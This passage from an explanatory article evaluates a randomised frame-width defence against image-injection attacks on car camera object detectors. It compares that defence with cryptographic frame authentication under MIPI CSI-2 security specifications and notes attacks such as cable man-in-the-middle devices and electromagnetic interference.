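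The camera recorded these tests at 5 frames per second, and the researchers converted the results to 20 frames per second. At the recorded rate, the longest success lasted 0.8 seconds, well short of 2.58 seconds. The conversion also assumes that the camera can change its width 20 times a second with a delay of at most one frame. If a 0.2-second delay did not shrink at the higher rate, it would span four frames, and the check would have to accept five widths. The chance of detecting a whole false frame would then fall from 77% to 51%.

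The assumption about stopping time is weaker. Some commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, according to the 2024 study of traffic-sign recognition systems. A few false frames might therefore make such a car stop for a sign that is no longer in the video. An attacker who wants to cause a collision also doesn't need the car to stop completely. Testing the defence on a car's real driving software would show how much these possibilities matter.

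### If the attacker can read the requests

Peri and Wool acknowledge that their defence fails against an attacker who can listen to the control channel. Such an attacker could prepare one false image for each width, which takes only eight images with three bits, and send the one that matches the latest request.

The researchers' assumption that the attacker can't read the requests is hard to defend, because their own tool for replacing whole frames uses a control command to pause the camera. Someone who can send commands on that channel may well be able to read them too. Varying the height as well as the width would make whole frames harder to fake, but it would not help against stripes or patches. An attacker who could read the requests would still know both numbers.

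Hardware placed in the camera's cable would also get around the defence. *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes a small computer, connected between a USB camera and a detector, that adds a precomputed pattern to the images. Such a device alters the current frame, so it could keep whatever width the camera used.

### What random settings cost

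The width check removes at most 14 of the image's 1,936 columns (0.7%), but the changing width could cause problems. If the driving software stretches every frame to a fixed width, an object near the edge could appear to move by up to 14 pixels between frames. The pedestrian in the earlier example, crossing 20 metres ahead, really moves only about 4 pixels between frames at 20 frames per second. The software could correct for the known width, but this would weaken Peri and Wool's claim that a car could add the defence without changing its driving software.

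They did not measure how the changes affect detection of real objects or report a false alarm rate on unattacked frames. At 20 frames per second, even one false alarm per 10,000 frames would mean one about every eight minutes.

Varying the camera's direction, its focal length or the car's speed, as Man and colleagues propose, would be harder to put into practice. Turning the camera needs a motor and could move important objects out of view, and changing the car's speed affects passengers and other traffic. The results would also be harder to check, because software can compare a frame's width exactly but has to estimate a change of direction from the scene. Peri and Wool mention a similar difficulty with varying the exposure time, which changes the brightness of the picture.

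The two proposals address different attacks. Changing the camera's direction or focal length is meant to disrupt attacks that use real patches, whereas changing the width barely alters the patch on the truck.

### Authenticating every frame

Cryptography can protect the video without random camera settings. The camera and the computer share a secret key, and the camera uses it to calculate a short code for the data it sends:

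code = function of (secret key, frame number, image data)

The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the data if the codes differ. Changing one pixel changes the code, so this would catch a patch that the width check can only distort. The frame number prevents an attacker from resending an old frame. The attacker can't learn the key by listening, whereas the width check sends its secret over the network before every frame.

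Peri and Wool agree that an authenticated connection would be a more comprehensive defence, but consider it much more complex than their own, which works with existing cameras. Car cameras often use a different connection, CSI-2. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that standard CSI-2 has neither encryption nor authentication.

MIPI Alliance (2024), the industry body behind CSI-2, has released specifications that add both. Under its *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, the camera and the computer verify each other's identity, then protect the data from the sensor chip to the processor. Encryption is optional, and carmakers can save power and processing by protecting only part of each frame, or none of it. An attacker could still alter any part that the code doesn't cover.

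MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a further specification, dated December 2025, that protects the camera's control channel. Peri and Wool left this kind of channel unprotected, although their camera used a different protocol. Encryption is optional in the new specification too, but a width check would need it because tamper protection alone does not hide the requested width. MIPI also planned updates for 2026 that would halve the number of steps in setting up a secure connection, so that cameras start faster.

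Sensor Tips reports that the OX08D20, an image sensor for cars, supports MIPI's protocol for protecting image data and is scheduled for mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Authentication protects images only while they travel between the two chips. As Jang notes, MIPI's protection ends at the processor, so malicious software there could alter the images after the check. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) uses hardware encryption on small devices so that the system no longer has to trust the sensor's driver software. Its results don't show whether this would work with the much larger data stream from a car's camera. Frames that arrive late but in the right order would also have valid authentication codes, so the computer needs a reliable clock to detect the delay.

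None of these defences helps when the false object is in front of the lens. The camera would record the screen on the truck at the requested width and attach a valid code to the picture. They also don't help if an attacker disturbs the sensor before it produces the image data. GhostShot, an attack described in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 GhostShot* (2026), uses electromagnetic interference to falsify images from CCD cameras and has misled object detectors. Most car cameras use CMOS sensors, so the attack would need to be tested separately on those.
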